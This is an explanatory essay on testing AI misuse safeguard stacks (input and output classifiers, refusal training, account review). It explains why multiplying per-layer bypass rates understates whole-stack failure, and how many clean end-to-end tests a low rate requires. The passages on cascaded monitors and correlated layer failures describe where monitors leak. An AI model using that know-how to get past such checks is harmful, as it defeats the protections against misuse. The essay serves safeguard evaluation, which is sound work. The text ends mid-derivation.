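# Testing whole AI safeguard stacks end to end versus multiplying per-layer estimates

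## Safeguard stacks and the two ways to estimate how often they fail

AI developers train their language models to refuse requests for dangerous help, such as instructions for making a biological weapon. People keep finding wordings, known as jailbreaks, that get the help anyway, so large developers add software that checks what users type, other software that checks what the model writes back, and a process for reviewing suspicious accounts. Together, all the safeguards around a deployed model form its safeguard stack, and each safeguard is a layer. *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, published by UK AISI, a British government institute that tests AI models, describes such safeguards as technical measures that keep users from getting harmful information or actions from a system.

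Before releasing a model, a developer needs to know how often a harmful request gets past the whole stack. The developer can attack the assembled stack many times and count the successes, or measure each layer's failure rate separately and multiply the results. The second method takes much less work, but its estimate for the same stack can be ten times lower.

### One harmful request, step by step

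Suppose a user asks for help growing a dangerous virus and hides the question inside a short story. The input check first scans the message, before the AI writes any answer. This check is usually a classifier, a model trained to sort text into categories. It may block the message or only flag it for closer inspection.

If the message gets through, it reaches the main model, whose refusal training is the next layer. During training, the developer rewarded the model for declining such requests, including disguised ones. The model often declines, which ends the attempt.

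If the model starts to answer, only the output check remains. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes one such check that monitors the model's activations, the internal numbers the network computes as it produces each word. When their pattern suggests that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the text on its way to the user and runs a separate check, which either blocks the answer or lets it resume. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes an alternative to blocking, in which classifiers trigger extra instructions to the model during a conversation to steer it toward a safe answer.

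Account review is the last layer, and by the time it happens the user may already have the answer. Software and sometimes human reviewers look at patterns across an account's conversations, and the developer can restrict or ban the account. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) claims that the earlier layers keep users from causing severe harm, and that if those layers fail, enforcement will catch the misuse before the harm happens. The second claim rests on OpenAI's view that an attacker would have to probe the model for weeks or months to build a weapon. That may well be right, but it applies to sustained misuse. Account review doesn't stop a single attempt, so the rates below leave it out.

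### What the two methods measure

A bypass is an attempt that gets the harmful result even though the safeguard, or the whole stack, should have stopped it. The per-layer bypass rate is the share of attempts that get past one layer when a tester switches off or ignores the others. The whole-stack bypass rate is the share that get past every layer of the assembled stack.

An end-to-end test is one attempt against the assembled stack. A person or another model scores it only on whether the harmful result came out, not on which layer stopped a failed attempt. A composed estimate is a failure rate for the whole stack, calculated from per-layer results, usually by multiplying them.

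Both kinds of measurement appear in the GPT-6 Astra card. For its main jailbreak evaluations, OpenAI attacked the model without its production safeguards, and the card notes that this covers only one layer. In a separate exercise, OpenAI's testers attacked the model and its safeguards together. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which describes the classifiers that guard Anthropic's Claude models, reports a larger end-to-end campaign. Testers made about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours and found one high-risk vulnerability. That count depends heavily on the definition of success, which required an attack to answer more than five of eight target questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

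Every such rate also depends on the attack distribution, which is the population of attempts that the tests sample. A stack that stops nearly all clumsy requests may stop far fewer from an expert, so a stack's bypass rate is defined only for a specified attack distribution.

### When an attempt must get past every layer

If any layer can stop an attempt on its own, a whole-stack bypass requires all of them to fail on that attempt. The input check misses it *and* the model answers *and* the output check misses the answer. The probability of such a joint event follows from the chain rule, which for two events A and B reads:

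P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

The last term is a conditional probability, meaning the share of cases where B happened among those where A happened. If A is "the attempt gets past the first layer" and B is "it gets past the second", then P(B given A) is the second layer's bypass rate on survivors, the attempts that got past the first layer. The rule is exact however the layers are related.

Anthropic's published results for its first generation of classifiers fit this form. Jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time against the model without classifiers and 4.4% of the time with them. Dividing 4.4% by 86% gives about 5%, the classifiers' miss rate on attempts the model's own training failed to stop. Multiplying 86% by that 5% necessarily returns the whole-stack figure, because the 5% came from tests with both layers present.

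A composed estimate multiplies P(A), the first layer's bypass rate, by P(B), the second layer's bypass rate over all attempts. The chain rule instead multiplies P(A) by P(B given A), the second layer's bypass rate among attempts that got past the first. The two results are equal only under independence, when getting past one layer does not change the chance of getting past another. Without independence, the calculation needs P(B given A), which separate tests of the layers do not measure.

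Engineers have long multiplied per-layer failure estimates for physical safety systems, under the same condition. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which covers the protective barriers at the LHC particle collider, allows multiplication only where the barriers fail independently under the conditions in question. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses the same arithmetic as the basic argument for layering AI defences, and criticises the field because everyone recommends layers but nobody works out how much protection a layer adds.

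*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) gives an example in which P(B) and P(B given A) are far apart. Yang studied gates, which check an AI agent's action, such as deleting a database, before the agent carries it out. The test set held 560 actions that the gates should have blocked. Two of the gates were language models acting as judges, and each missed 10.5% of these actions. Multiplying those rates gives an estimate of 1.1%, or about six actions, missed by both. In fact, both missed the same 29, or 5.2%. So when one judge missed an action, the other missed it about half the time.

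Yang also paired a judge with a layer of 174 fixed text patterns. The patterns missed 13.4% of the actions, and the judge again missed 10.5%. Multiplying these rates gives 1.4%, close to the observed 1.3% (7 of 560), because the judge missed about 9% of what the patterns had missed, nearly the same as its overall rate. Actions that a gate referred to a human counted as caught, and no attacker was adapting to the gates, so these results are weak evidence of how the gates would perform against a determined opponent. Still, multiplication was nearly right for this pair of layers and wrong by a factor of almost five for another pair in the same study.

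A second layer can be worth having even when its failures overlap with the first's. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, point out that adding it lowers the bypass rate by P(A) × (1 − P(B given A)), which is positive if the second layer stops anything the first lets through. In Yang's pair of judges, the second halved the misses, less than the nine-tenths cut expected from its own score.

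The chain rule also needs A and B to be events in the same attempt. If a tester writes one prompt to beat the input check and another to beat the model's refusals, the two success rates describe different prompts, and it is unclear what probability their product would represent. Alotaibi and Ahmed add that when layers run in sequence, a layer that rewrites a prompt or adds text to it changes what the next layer receives. They therefore treat the success rate of attacks on the assembled stack as a separate quantity, because layer-by-layer results do not show whether it is high or low.

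### When a cheap filter controls an expensive check

Some pairs of layers look like two barriers in a row but catch a harmful message only if both layers detect it. Carefully checking every message is expensive, so developers often run a cheap filter first and send only the messages it flags to the careful check. Engineers call this a cascade. If the filter misses a harmful message, the careful check never runs, and if the filter flags it, the careful check can still misjudge it. If the two layers err independently, the pair's detection rate is therefore the product of their individual detection rates.

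The monitor in the ChatGPT agent card is built this way. A fast classifier flags content about biology, and only flagged content goes to a slower reasoning model that looks for dangerous help. OpenAI reported that the first caught 96.0% of biology content and the second caught 83.8% of the harmful content in a set of hard examples. Multiplying gives a detection rate of 80.4% and a miss rate of 19.6%. Somebody who took the two parts for independent barriers would multiply the miss rates instead, 4.0% by 16.2%, and get 0.65%, which is thirty times lower. (OpenAI measured the two parts on different material, so the 19.6% illustrates the arithmetic and is not an estimate for the real monitor.)

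The card's summary makes this mistake easy to make, because it says that an attempt must bypass the model's refusals "and all layers of system protection". That is correct for refusals and the monitor as a whole, but within the monitor, content that gets past the topic classifier does not face a second tier. The attacker's remaining difficulty is that the content has to get past the classifier more than once, because the monitor scans user messages, the results of outside tools and final answers.

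Dependence matters much less in a cascade. With miss rates of 4.0% and 16.2%, a cascade misses between 16.2% and 20.2%, however the failures overlap. Two full barriers with the same miss rates could let through anywhere from zero to 4.0%, while the product gives 0.65%. If the two parts tend to miss the same things, multiplying slightly overstates the cascade's miss rate but understates that of the two barriers, perhaps by a lot. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) shows that when AI agents back one another up and their failures go together, multiplying overstates how much the backup helps.

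Developers accept the extra misses of a cascade because it saves money and annoys fewer legitimate users. False alarms combine in the opposite way to misses. If any layer can block, every layer's false alarms reach the user, but a cascade refuses a harmless message only when both parts wrongly flag it, so the filter can be very sensitive. In the system that Cunningham and colleagues tested on live traffic, the first stage passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second, and the system refused only 0.05% of queries. Its second stage combines the scores of both parts into one, so testers have no separate second verdict to measure and multiply.

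Real stacks mix the two structures. In the GPT-6 Astra stack, several topic classifiers run side by side, and any of them can send content to the careful check. If we ignore the check that pauses the text, a harmful answer gets out when the model fails to refuse and either every topic classifier misses the content or the careful check misjudges it. A composed estimate has to combine the per-layer estimates according to this logic, which requires knowing how the layers are connected.

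### An example stack

Suppose a hypothetical stack has three layers, each able to stop an attempt by itself. When the layers are measured separately on the same attack distribution, the bypass rate is 5% for the input check, 10% for refusal training and 20% for the output check. The composed estimate is 0.05 × 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.001, or 0.1%.

The table shows what happens to 10,000 attempts on this stack in two cases. In the first, the layers fail independently. In the second, attempts that get past one layer are more likely to get past the next, so refusal training fails on 40% of the attempts that reach it, and the output check misses 50% of those that get past refusal training.

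| Layer | Bypass rate by itself | Attempts left, independent failures | Attempts left, overlapping failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input check | 5% | 500 | 500 |
| Refusal training | 10% | 50 | 200 |
| Output check | 20% | 10 | 100 |

The whole-stack bypass rate is 0.1% in the first case and 1% in the second, but the separate measurements are the same in both. In the second case, refusal training still fails on 1,000 of the 10,000 attempts, but 200 of those failures fall on attempts that the input check also missed, compared with 50 if the two layers failed independently. Given only the separate measurements, the true rate could be as low as zero or as high as 5%, since only 5% of attempts get past the input check.

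End-to-end testing would distinguish the two cases, but it would take many attempts. A thousand attempts on the assembled stack would produce about one bypass in the first case and about ten in the second, and showing with confidence that a rate is as low as 0.1% takes several thousand. The same thousand attempts on each layer alone would produce about 50, 100 and 200 bypasses, enough to estimate each rate fairly well. The two methods therefore differ in how much testing they need to establish a given bypass rate, and also in what can make their results wrong. End-to-end tests can mislead if the attempts do not resemble real attacks or if the grader makes mistakes. A composed estimate has both of these problems, and it can also be wrong by a factor of ten even when every per-layer rate is correct.

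## How many tests a low bypass rate requires

Suppose the developer of the example stack has multiplied the per-layer rates to get 0.1%, and now wants end-to-end tests to show that the whole-stack bypass rate is no higher than that target. The simplest plan is a zero-failure test, in which the developer fixes a number of attempts in advance, runs them all against the assembled stack, and passes the stack only if no attempt gets through. A 0.1% target requires 2,995 attempts if the developer accepts a 5% chance of passing a stack whose bypass rate is exactly 0.1%.

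### The zero-failure bound

Write p for the stack's true bypass rate on some attack distribution, and n for the number of tests. If each test is an independent random draw from that distribution, a single test ends without a bypass with probability 1 − p, and all n tests do so with probability

P(no bypass in n tests) = (1 − p)^n

(Near-copies of one prompt are not independent draws, and a grader that overlooks bypasses spoils the count. Assume for now that neither problem arises.)

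With p = 0.001, a series of 100 tests comes out clean about 90% of the time, a series of 1,000 about 37% of the time, and a series of 2,995 just under 5% of the time. A stack with a higher rate has an even smaller chance of getting through. Chang (2026), in *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models*, proves the general version: if n is large enough that (1 − p)^n is at most 0.05 at the target rate, then no stack at or above the target passes more than 5% of the time. Solving for n gives

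n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

rounded up to a whole number. Replacing 0.05 with 0.01 gives the number for 99% confidence.

The same equation can be solved for the bypass rate, p. After n tests with no bypass, the 95% upper confidence bound on p is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), the rate at which n tests would all be clean exactly 5% of the time. Bounds calculated this way lie above the true rate in at least 95% of repetitions. Painsky (2022), in *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events*, shows how to simplify the formula. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln(0.05) is −2.996, so the bound is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

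Medical researchers know the rule from a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, retell its main example. An established contrast agent, which radiologists give to patients, causes a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000. A new agent has been given to 167 patients, and none has reacted. The rule puts the upper limit on its risk at 3/167, or 1.8%, which is twelve times the old agent's known risk, so the absence of reactions doesn't show that the new agent is as safe as the old one. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, gave the same warning to surgeons reporting series of operations without complications, and said the approximation holds for n > 30.

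The table gives the exact number of clean tests for a range of targets.

| Target rate | Tests at 95% confidence | Tests at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 460,515 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2,995,731 | 4,605,168 |

Raising confidence from 95% to 99% takes about 50% more tests, while lowering the target bypass rate tenfold takes ten times as many. The testers in Anthropic's end-to-end campaign averaged about 114 attempts an hour. At that pace, a target of 1 in 1,000 takes 26 hours, and a target of 1 in 1,000,000 takes about 26,000 hours, or some thirteen years of full-time work for one person. Automated attacks run much faster, but they give the developer more reason to doubt that the attempts resemble real ones. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) applies the same bound to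 a program that should fail at most once in a billion runs, which requires three billion runs without a failure.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compares such numbers with the sizes of the test sets AI developers use. AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. That is more than the 299 needed to show a bypass rate below 1 in 100, but far fewer than the 2,995 needed for 1 in 1,000. If a model refuses all 520, the upper bound on its bypass rate is 0.57%. After auditing eight test suites, Kaur concludes that they are large enough for common kinds of harm but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

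Published bounds for clean results can differ slightly because papers use different conventions. *NetInjectBench* (2026) tests AI agents that manage computer networks against instructions that an attacker has planted in their input. A gate that checks the agents' actions against a policy let through no unsafe action in 240 attack scenarios, and the paper gives an upper bound of 1.58%. The formula above gives 1.24%. Most of the gap arises because the paper reports a two-sided 95% interval, which allows only a 2.5% chance that the true rate lies above it. An exact two-sided interval would end at 1.53%, and the rest of the gap comes from the paper's use of the Wilson interval, which is an approximation. The upper bound of a two-sided interval is roughly 3.7/n instead of 3/n, so a reader comparing two clean results needs to know which kind of interval each one uses.

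### When some attempts get through

A single bypass ends a zero-failure test, but it doesn't make the data useless. The exact upper bound after k bypasses in n tests, which Clopper and Pearson published in 1934, follows the same reasoning. It is the rate u at which k *or fewer* bypasses would occur with probability 5%. For one bypass the equation is

(1 − u)^n + n × u × (1 − u)^(n−1) = 0.05

where the first term is the chance of no bypass and the second is the chance of exactly one. With k = 0 only the first term remains, so the zero-failure bound is a special case of this one. For low rates the solutions are close to 4.74/n after one bypass, 6.30/n after two and 7.75/n after three.

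Most statistical software can solve the equation directly. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) solves it this way for an AI guardrail, where k is the number of attacks the guardrail missed. The bound is the 95th percentile of a beta distribution, a standard probability distribution on the range from 0 to 1, with parameters k + 1 and n − k.

The exact method matters most when a safeguard performs well. The textbook formula for a confidence interval estimates the spread from the observed rate, so an observed rate of zero shrinks the interval to a single point. *CORE-RL* (2026), a method for certifying AI control policies, uses the exact Clopper-Pearson bound because common approximations fall well short of their stated confidence near 0% and 100%. The exact bound provides at least the stated confidence for any sample size and true rate, provided the tests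 are independent and share one failure probability.

To show with 95% confidence that the bypass rate is no higher than 1 in 1,000, a developer needs 4,742 tests if one bypass occurs, 6,294 if two occur and 7,752 if three occur. With three bypasses, the observed rate is about 1 in 2,600, well below the 1 in 1,000 that the tests support. The upper confidence bound moves closer to the observed rate as the number of bypasses grows, but the gap stays wide at the small counts typical of a good stack.

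### Good stacks often fail

The zero-failure test limits how often a bad stack passes, but a good stack can still fail it. Suppose the target is a bypass rate of 1 in 1,000 and a stack's true rate is 1 in 10,000. The chance of 2,995 tests without a bypass is 0.9999^2,995, or 74%, so about a quarter of such stacks fail. A stack with a true rate of 1 in 2,000, half the target, passes only 22% of the time.

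These chances depend almost entirely on the ratio of the true rate to the target. If the ratio is r, the chance of passing is about 0.05^r, which is why Chang finds the same 22% for a rate of 1 in 200 against a target of 1 in 100. For a 95% chance of passing, the true rate has to be about 58 times lower than the target, so a stack taking a zero-failure test for 1 in 1,000 would have to let through fewer than 1 in 58,000.

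Adding more tests makes this worse if the developer still allows no bypasses. A stack with a bypass rate of 1 in 10,000 has a 37% chance of getting through 10,000 tests without one. More tests help only if the developer decides in advance to tolerate some bypasses and uses the Clopper-Pearson numbers. All four plans in the table keep the chance of a false pass at 5% for a target of 1 in 1,000.

| Bypasses allowed | Tests | Chance of passing at a true rate of 1 in 2,000 | Chance of passing at a true rate of 1 in 10,000 |
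|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 4,742 | 31% | 92% |
| 2 | 6,294 | 39% | 97% |
| 3 | 7,752 | 46% | 99% |

If a stack's true bypass rate is a tenth of the target, allowing one bypass is probably worth the extra 1,747 tests, since it cuts the risk of wrongly failing the stack from 26% to 8%. If the true rate is half the target, the smallest plan that passes the stack at least 80% of the time allows twelve bypasses and requires about 19,400 tests, six and a half times as many as the zero-failure test.

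*Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) turns this calculation into a planning tool for safety gates, which release an AI system's output only when it looks reliable enough. The formula finds the largest number of errors that would still let the gate pass, then computes how often a gate with a given true error rate would make that many errors or fewer. With a target error rate of 10% and a true rate of 5%, a gate needs 179 test cases for an 80% chance of passing. If there are fifty groups of cases, each with its own guarantee, and all fifty guarantees must hold together with 95% confidence, each group needs 450 cases. If the true error rate rises from 5% to 9%, just under the target, each group needs 13,407.

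The number of claims matters much less than the distance from the target. A developer who wants one 95% statement to cover ten kinds of harm can divide the allowed 5% by ten. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (Colombi, Beraha and colleagues, 2026) gives the resulting ceiling for M categories in which nothing has happened in n tests as ln(M/0.05)/n. For ten kinds of harm and a target of 1 in 1,000, each kind needs 5,296 clean tests instead of 2,995. The total still grows to almost 53,000 if every kind needs its own attempts.

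### Patching, retesting and when to stop

Suppose the two-thousandth attempt gets through, and the developer patches the stack to block that attack and runs another 996 tests. Reporting 2,995 attempts without a bypass would be misleading.

The report would be wrong even if the patch worked. The formula (1 − p)^n applies only if one stack with one bypass rate produced every result, but the first 1,999 clean results came from the old version. The report also leaves out the bypass. If a developer may delete each bypass after a patch and keep counting the clean attempts, every stack that sometimes stops an attack will eventually reach 2,995 clean attempts, whatever its bypass rate. If the patches achieved nothing, a stack that lets through 1 in 100 attacks would get there after about thirty deletions.

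Starting again from zero after each patch looks much stricter. *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) examines this policy for protection software that had to shut down a nuclear reactor when sensors detected trouble. The target was at most 1 failure in 1,000 demands, which was modest because there were other lines of defence. The plan was to run 5,000 simulated demands without a failure, although 4,603 would have given 99% confidence. After any failure, the operator would have to fix the fault, and one proposal was to treat the repaired software as new and repeat the same test.

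Littlewood and Wright object that software retested often enough will eventually pass, even if nobody fixes anything. A stack whose bypass rate is exactly at the target has a 40% chance of passing a test at 95% confidence at least once in ten rounds. They also argue that restarting the test after a failure discards evidence, since an early failure suggests that the software is poor and that the next version may be too.

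Under their alternative, the software passes once the total number of demands, counting those from before and after any repair, is large enough for the total number of failures. For a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 at 99% confidence, the totals are 4,602 demands with no failures, 6,635 with one, 8,402 with two and 10,041 with three. If the first failure comes on demand 1,000, the repaired software has to handle 5,635 more demands without failing, which is a longer test than the original. If it comes on the last demand, 2,033 more are enough. When testers run the demands in batches by type, they have to finish the whole series before applying the totals, because a failure that comes early in a sorted sequence might have come late in a random one.

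This rule gives the developer no credit for the repair. Littlewood and Wright's reason is that nobody knows how much of the failure rate a single fault caused. They concede that the rule is not cautious enough in one respect, because it assumes the repair did no harm, and a bad fix can raise the failure rate by any amount. The same concern applies to safeguards, because retraining a classifier on one attack may change how it handles thousands of others.

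These Bayesian totals do not keep the false-pass chance at 1% when the tester checks the results along the way. A system exactly at the target has a 1.0% chance of surviving the first stage and a further 0.6% chance of failing once and then surviving to the second total. That makes 1.6%, and later stages add more. A developer who promises a fixed false-pass chance therefore has to plan for the extra opportunities to pass.

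For a stack that changes after each bypass, one valid plan is to test every version from zero and halve the allowed chance of a false pass, meaning that a version passes despite missing the target, each time. If the total allowed chance is 5%, the original stack gets 2.5% and needs 3,688 tests without a bypass for a target of 1 in 1,000. The first patched version gets 1.25% and needs 4,380, and the next needs 5,073. However many versions the developer tries, the chance of ever passing one that misses the target stays below 5%, and each version's test is only about 693 attempts longer than the last. Each version needs new attempts, so an attack used to write a patch can't count as a test of the patched stack.

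If the stack does not change, the developer can instead use a confidence sequence, a series of bounds, one after each test, constructed so that all of them hold at once with 95% probability. Chang proves that a tester may then stop at any time, including as soon as the bound drops below the target, and the chance of a false pass will still not exceed 5%. An ordinary 95% bound does not guarantee this, because a tester who recomputes it after each test and stops once it drops below the target gives the stack many chances to pass by luck. The extra testing seems manageable, since *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* puts the increase in the number of tests at a small factor.

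### What the 95% refers to

The zero-failure and Clopper-Pearson formulas give frequentist bounds, which treat the true rate as a fixed unknown number. The 95% describes the method. If many developers computed their ceilings this way, at least 95% of the ceilings would lie above the true rates. This does not mean that a particular stack has a 95% chance of meeting its target once it has passed.

Suppose 100 stacks all take the 2,995-attempt test. Ninety have a true bypass rate of 1 in 1,000 or slightly higher, and ten have a rate of 1 in 10,000. On average, about 4.5 of the ninety pass by luck, and about 7.4 of the ten pass. Nearly four in ten of the stacks that passed therefore miss the target, even though the test passes only about 5% of the stacks that miss it. The chance that a passing stack meets the target depends on how many of the tested stacks met it to begin with.

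Bayesian statistics includes that starting point in the calculation. Before testing, the developer chooses a prior, a probability distribution that expresses their beliefs about p. The test results then update the prior to a posterior. A Bayesian 95% bound does mean that p lies below the bound with probability 95%, given the prior and the data.

The uniform prior treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After n clean tests, the probability that p is at most u is 1 − (1 − u)^(n+1). Setting this to 0.95 gives the same equation as before with n + 1 in place of n, so a target of 1 in 1,000 needs 2,994 tests instead of 2,995. Littlewood and Wright prove that the difference is exactly one test for any number of failures. People who misread a frequentist bound as a probability about the stack are therefore nearly right if a uniform prior is appropriate, which it was not for the 100 stacks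 above.

Another common choice is the Jeffreys prior, a beta distribution with both parameters equal to one half. A uniform prior over p is not uniform over the logarithm of p, so the answer depends on which scale the analyst picks. The Jeffreys prior avoids this dependence. Its density rises steeply near 0 and near 1, but only the peak near 0 matters after a clean series, so the bound is lower than with a uniform prior.

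| Method | 95% upper bound after n clean tests | Clean tests for 1 in 1,000 | Expected rate after 2,995 clean tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequentist | about 3.00/n | 2,995 | not defined |
| Uniform prior | about 3.00/(n + 1) | 2,994 | 1 in 2,997 |
| Jeffreys prior | about 1.92/n | about 1,920 | 1 in 5,992 |

Statisticians often describe both priors as noninformative, yet one requires a third fewer tests than the other. Winkler and colleagues show that such disagreement can be made as large as one likes. For the 167 patients, priors that put even more weight near 0 and 1 push the 95% bound from 1.8% towards zero, with no change in the data. All these symmetrical priors also put half their weight on rates above 50%, though nobody believed the contrast agent's rate was that high. Winkler and colleagues recommend a prior based on real evidence instead. A developer who reports a Bayesian bound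 should at least name the prior. Of the two, the uniform prior is the safer default because its bound stays very close to the frequentist one.

The Bayesian approach can also predict the results of future attempts, which matter more to whoever runs the stack. With a uniform prior and n clean tests, the chance that the next m attempts are also clean is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). After 2,995 clean tests, there is a 25% chance of at least one bypass in the next 1,000 attempts, and a 99.7% chance of at least one in the next million. Littlewood and Wright prefer requirements based on such predictions for critical systems. A bound of 1 in 1,000 at 99% confidence leaves a 1% chance that the true rate is higher and doesn't limit how much higher, so they think it rash to act as if the rate were 1 in 1,000. A prediction takes those higher rates into account, and it requires more extra testing after a failure.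 If the requirement is an 82% chance of no failures in the next 1,000 demands, software that passes every test again needs 4,602 test demands, but software that fails once needs 9,681 in total, compared with 6,635 under the rule based on a bound.

For a similar reason, an upper bound is a poor substitute for the rate in later calculations. Winkler and colleagues describe a newborn who was the first to test positive in a screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the rule-of-three upper bound as the test's false-alarm rate gave the child a 1.8% chance of having the disorder, while using the mean of a posterior based on expert advice gave 5.3%. The upper bound looked cautious but led to a lower estimate of the child's risk. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns about combining several such bounds, because the pessimism compounds and the result no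 longer corresponds to the 5% level. The same would happen if a developer multiplied the upper bounds of several layers.

### Why a clean series never shows a rate of zero

For any bypass rate p below 1, the chance of seeing no bypass in n tests, (1 − p)^n, is greater than zero, and for very low rates it is close to one. A stack that lets through 1 attempt in 1,000,000 will show no bypass in 2,995 tests 99.7% of the time, and a perfect stack will show none 100% of the time, so the test results can hardly distinguish the two. A larger n would separate them, but some lower rate would then pass almost as easily. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) computes Clopper-Pearson bounds for a language model's chance of producing harmful text, and the lower bound is zero when no sample is harmful. The data are then compatible with zero and with every rate up to the upper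 bound.

Kaur measures the strength of a clean result by how far it should shift the odds between a given bypass rate and half that rate. With 520 prompts, a clean result cuts the odds of a 1% rate against a 0.5% rate by a factor of about 14, which is strong evidence. For 0.1% against 0.05%, it cuts the odds by a factor of only about 1.3, which is almost no evidence. Even 100,000 independent clean tests can't cut the odds in half once the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. For harms rarer than that, Kaur argues, developers should stop asking for larger test sets and look for other kinds of evidence.

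A bypass that testers can reproduce is different, because it settles at once that the rate is above zero on that attack distribution.

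## What multiplying per-layer rates assumes

Suppose a stack has three layers that each let through 1% of attempts, and its developer wants to claim a whole-stack bypass rate of 1 in 1,000,000. A zero-failure test of that claim takes about 3 million attempts on the assembled stack. Measuring each layer separately and multiplying the rates takes about 3,300 attempts.

The smaller number comes from running 1,100 tests on each layer. At a 1% bypass rate, these tests produce about 11 bypasses. A count of 11 typically varies by chance by about its square root, 3.3, so each measured rate has a relative error of about 30%. Multiplying three such rates raises the error to a little over 50%, which is tolerable in an estimate of one in a million. A fourth layer with the same rate would add 1,100 tests to the composed estimate and increase the direct test to about 300 million attempts.

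The whole saving depends on independence, because none of the 3,300 tests puts the same attempt through two layers.

### A published multiplication

Patil (2026), in *CivicShield*, proposes seven layers of defence for government chatbots and multiplies the bypass rates of four of them. The calculation concerns crescendo attacks, in which a user begins with harmless questions and escalates over many turns. Patil puts the bypass rate at 30% for a filter that classifies the intent of messages, 15% for a tracker that follows where the conversation is heading, 20% for a detector of unusual behaviour and 5% for human reviewers:

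0.30 × 0.15 × 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.00045, or 0.045%

All four inputs are Patil's estimates from the literature, each justified in a few words, and none was measured on these layers. Patil assumes human reviewers miss 5% of attempts because they catch most of the cases flagged to them. But an attempt that gets past the first three layers probably carries no flag, so no reviewer sees it. Multiplying only the first three rates gives 0.9%, twenty times the published figure.

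Patil presents the 0.045% as an idealised case and says that the independence assumption "must be critically examined". The filter, the tracker and the detector all rely on the meaning of the text, so a conversation that imitates a legitimate one well may get past all three. For correlations of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, Patil gives whole-stack rates of 0.8%, 3.5% and 8.2%. These figures are wrong, because the formula printed with them, a weighted geometric average of the product and the worst layer's rate, gives about 0.3%, 1.2% and 4.3%. The whole-stack rate also can't exceed 5% at any correlation if the reviewers miss only 5% of attempts.

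### Correlation and the ceiling

For two layers there is an exact formula. Give each attempt a score of 1 against a layer if it gets past and 0 if it doesn't. The correlation ρ between the two layers' scores is their covariance, P(both) − p1·p2, divided by their two standard deviations, √(p1(1 − p1)) and √(p2(1 − p2)). Rearranging gives

P(both) = p1·p2 + ρ·√(p1(1 − p1)·p2(1 − p2))

The first term is the composed estimate and the second is its error. For layers with rates of 5% and 10%, the product is 0.5% and the square root is about 6.5%. A correlation of 0.3 therefore adds almost two percentage points, and the joint rate is about 2.5%, five times the product. (The two language-model judges in Yang's study had a correlation of about 0.43.)

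The same correlation does more damage when the layers are better. The table takes two layers with equal rates.

| Bypass rate of each layer | Product | Joint rate if ρ = 0.1 | Joint rate if ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.11% | 0.31% |
| 0.1% | 0.0001% | 0.010% | 0.030% |

If two layers each fail 10% of the time and their failures have a correlation of 0.3, the product of their failure rates is too low by a factor of almost four, and at 0.1% each it is too low by a factor of 300. At low rates, the joint failure rate is close to the correlation times the single-layer rate, so cutting both layers' failure rates tenfold at a fixed correlation cuts the joint rate only about tenfold, instead of a hundredfold. For the 0.1% layers, a correlation of 0.001 is enough to double the joint rate, and that is too small to notice in an ordinary data set.

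Patil also derives an upper limit on the whole-stack failure rate, but multiplies the product of the per-layer rates by the correction for overlap, whereas the exact formula adds the correction to the product. The limit can't be right, because two identical copies of a filter that fails 1% of the time fail together 1% of the time, and Patil's limit for them is 0.0101%.

With three or more layers, knowing exactly how often each pair fails together is not enough to calculate how often all the layers fail together. Suppose three layers each miss 1% of attempts, and any two of them fail independently. If every attempt that gets past two layers also gets past the third, all three fail on 1 attempt in 10,000, which is 100 times the 1 in 1,000,000 predicted by multiplying their rates.

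Even if the developer knows nothing about dependence between the layers, the whole-stack rate can't exceed the smallest per-layer rate, as in the example stack. For the three 1% layers, the separate measurements allow any whole-stack rate from zero to 1%, and 1% is 10,000 times the product. Per-layer rates can't support a stronger claim than this upper limit without an assumption about dependence, so the second and third layers don't let the developer claim a lower rate than the first alone would.

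### Why layers built separately fail together

People who multiply per-layer rates usually expect the layers to fail independently because different teams built them in different ways. Software engineers had the same hope for N-version programming, which dates from 1978 according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). In this method, several teams write a program to the same specification without talking to each other, and the system runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. If the versions fail independently, combining a few mediocre programs produces an extremely reliable system.

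Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that the hope can fail even if the teams have no influence on each other at all. For each input x, let θ(x) be the share of all the programs teams might write that would fail on x. Later authors call this the difficulty of the input. Two programs from separate teams both fail on x with probability θ(x) × θ(x), so for any one input the failures are independent. In use, however, the input varies, and the chance that both programs fail is the average of θ² over all inputs. The average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance, so

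P(both fail) = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

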